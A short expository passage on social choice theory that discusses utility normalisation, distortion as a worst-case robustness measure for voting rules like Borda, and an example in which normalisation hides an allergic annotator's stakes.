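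Arrow considered normalising everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up, but called this "extremely unsatisfactory" because an option that everyone ranks below another could affect the result. Gonczarowski and Segev derive a different measure from six axioms. It considers only outcomes for which no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and scales each person's utilities by the gap between their best and worst of these outcomes. It then reports the average loss per person instead of a ratio. The axioms don't assume a comparison between people, but the resulting measure counts everyone's gap equally. It also requires people's preferences over lotteries, which rankings don't contain.

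Defenders can reply that distortion is a robustness test. The rule does not use the utilities, and the test only checks whether its choice could be disastrous under any utilities in a wide range. This reply is more convincing when different normalisations give similar results. For the fifteen annotators, if everyone's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, the worst-case ratios are 1.86 for A, 2.17 for C and 5 for B, which puts the three responses in the same order as before. But the table of noisy rankings shows that a different model of how people answer can reverse the advantage of counting first places over the Borda rule.

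The range of utilities considered may also leave out the cases that matter most. In the earlier example of two recipes, fourteen annotators slightly prefer the one with peanuts and the fifteenth is allergic. If each person's utilities must add up to 1, choosing the peanut recipe can lose at most a factor of 8/7, or about 1.14, in welfare. The choice looks almost harmless because the normalisation rules out the possibility that the allergic annotator has more at stake than anyone else.
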